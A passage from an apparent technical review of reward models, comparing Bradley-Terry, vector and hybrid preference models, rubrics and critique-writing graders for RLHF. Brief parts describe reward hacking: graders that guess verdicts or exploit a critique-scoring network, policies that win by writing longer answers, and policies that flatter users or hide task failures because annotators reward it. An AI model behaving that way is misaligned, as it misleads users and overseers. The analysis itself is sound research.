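The largest gain, 7.4 points, shrinks to 1.2 when the second team trains both models itself, mainly because its Bradley-Terry model is better. Most of the original gain therefore probably came from a weak baseline. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beats Bradley-Terry by 1.7 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, but each score has a sampling error of more than a point. Huang and colleagues emphasize the category for questions with several right answers, where the Llama hybrid scores 74.5 and Bradley-Terry 73.5, a difference of one question in about a hundred.

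Representing cycles can't raise a model's score on these benchmarks, because nearly all their questions ask for a single best response, which a scalar could always rank first. If the gains are real, they must come from something else, such as extra capacity, limits on the size of the scores, or a cyclic part that absorbs inconsistent labels and leaves a cleaner scalar. Removing individual components doesn't show which explanation is right. Without prompt-dependent scaling of the cyclic part, the smaller Gemma hybrid lost 1.1 points on RewardBench 2, but the larger Llama hybrid gained 0.4.

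Zhang and colleagues tested cycles directly. They took triples of responses from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed the criterion from one pair to the next so that the preferences formed a cycle. The vector model predicted 100% of these preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A scalar model can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, or 67%. The result confirms that a vector model can learn cycles, but these cycles came from switching criteria, not from choices anyone had made. The four test sets were also small, with 216 to 363 examples each, and used different pairs from the same dataset as the training examples.

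Both teams then used their models to train policies. In each round of self-play preference optimization, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each beats the others, and training makes the responses that win often more likely. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' vector model had higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. After correction for length, their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12. They wrote longer answers in every comparison, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969.

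Huang and colleagues report better results after the length correction. Their policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 33.1%, and used preference models built on Gemma 2B.

| Preference model and training | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Vector | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| Hybrid | 39.7% | 43.0% |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 40.3% | 44.8% |

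The last method multiplies the scalar part by $1 + 1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$. These weights are 2 and 0 in round 1, and the cyclic part's weight reaches only 0.42 by round 3. The policy therefore learned from just the scalar part in round 1, but it still beat the Bradley-Terry version by three points. That gain can't come from teaching the policy about cycles. It may come from training the scalar part alongside a cyclic part, or from doubling the scalar part's weight.

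A fairer test would use human judgments on closed triples and hold out whole pairs. It would compare the vector model with a Bradley-Terry model that has a final layer of the same size and the same limits on its scores. If cycles explain the vector model's advantage, that advantage should appear mainly on prompts where people's choices formed cycles.

### Several scores that become one

Some reward models give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. They usually need annotations for each quality, but they let a developer see why a response scored well. ArmoRM, for example, scores several qualities but then combines them into one number. Any fixed weighted sum produces a transitive ranking, and the choice of weights can change which answer ranks first. If one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for style, and another scores 0.6 for both, equal weights favor the second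 answer by 0.60 to 0.55, while a 70% weight on accuracy favors the first by 0.69 to 0.60. Keeping the scores separate also allows rules that no weighted sum can express, such as rejecting any response below a minimum safety score.

If a model predicts a distribution of scores, the developer still has to choose how to summarize it. Suppose 60% of people would rate a response 10 and the rest would rate it 0. Its average of 6 is higher than that of a response everyone rates 5, but it does worse if the developer looks only at the lowest tenth of ratings. Either summary is a scalar. The developer could instead use the distributions to compute how often each response beats each other one. A game between policies would then account for cases like the Efron dice, where die C has the highest average but loses to die B two times out of three.

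The total score on a rubric has the same limits as any other weighted sum. A medical rubric might give five points for the right dose, three for a warning about interactions and one for a clear layout. An answer that gets the dose wrong can still earn four points unless the developer makes the right dose a condition for earning any points.

Language models that grade responses can write a critique before giving a verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, show why the verdict alone is a poor training signal for such graders: with only two possible answers, a grader can guess. They compared graders' critiques with human ones and estimated that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even in leading models. One smaller grader reached 44%. (Another language model judged the match between critiques. On a hand-checked set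 of just 49, the best judges agreed with people about 90% of the time.)

Their remedy gives the grader extra reward when its critique makes the same main points as a human's. Because human critiques are expensive, they train another network to predict this reward for examples without one. Although this network scores critiques rather than responses, it still outputs a single number, and the grader can still learn to exploit its errors.

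### The case for keeping the scalar

Training on pairwise preferences can lead to the same policy that ordinary RLHF aims for. Koriyama and Liang consider a version of the game in which the payoff is the log-odds of winning. If Bradley-Terry holds, the payoff is $r(y) - r(y')$, and its average is the first policy's average reward minus the second's. The opponent's choice then doesn't affect which policy is best, so each player maximizes reward under its KL penalty, and the equilibrium is the policy that RLHF targets.

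They also study preferences close to this case, for which the first round of their Nash algorithm gives nearly the same policy as training on a scalar reward equal to each response's average payoff against the reference policy. The cyclic part of the preferences mainly affects the second round, and later rounds make smaller corrections. A developer whose preference data is mildly cyclic could therefore start with a scalar reward, then try one more round with a pairwise model and check whether people prefer the result.

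The scalar also gives training a fixed target, and the latest model is the one to deploy. A scalar model often predicts preferences about as well as richer models do. The vector model had no advantage on RewardBench 2 with Llama 8B, and Chawla and colleagues' mixture of rankings predicted choices between jokes hardly better than a single set of scores did.

Many failures of reward models are not caused by the scalar reward. If annotators prefer flattery or can't see that a task failed, a preference model will learn the same judgments. The equilibrium policy will then flatter users or hide its failures because those responses win comparisons.
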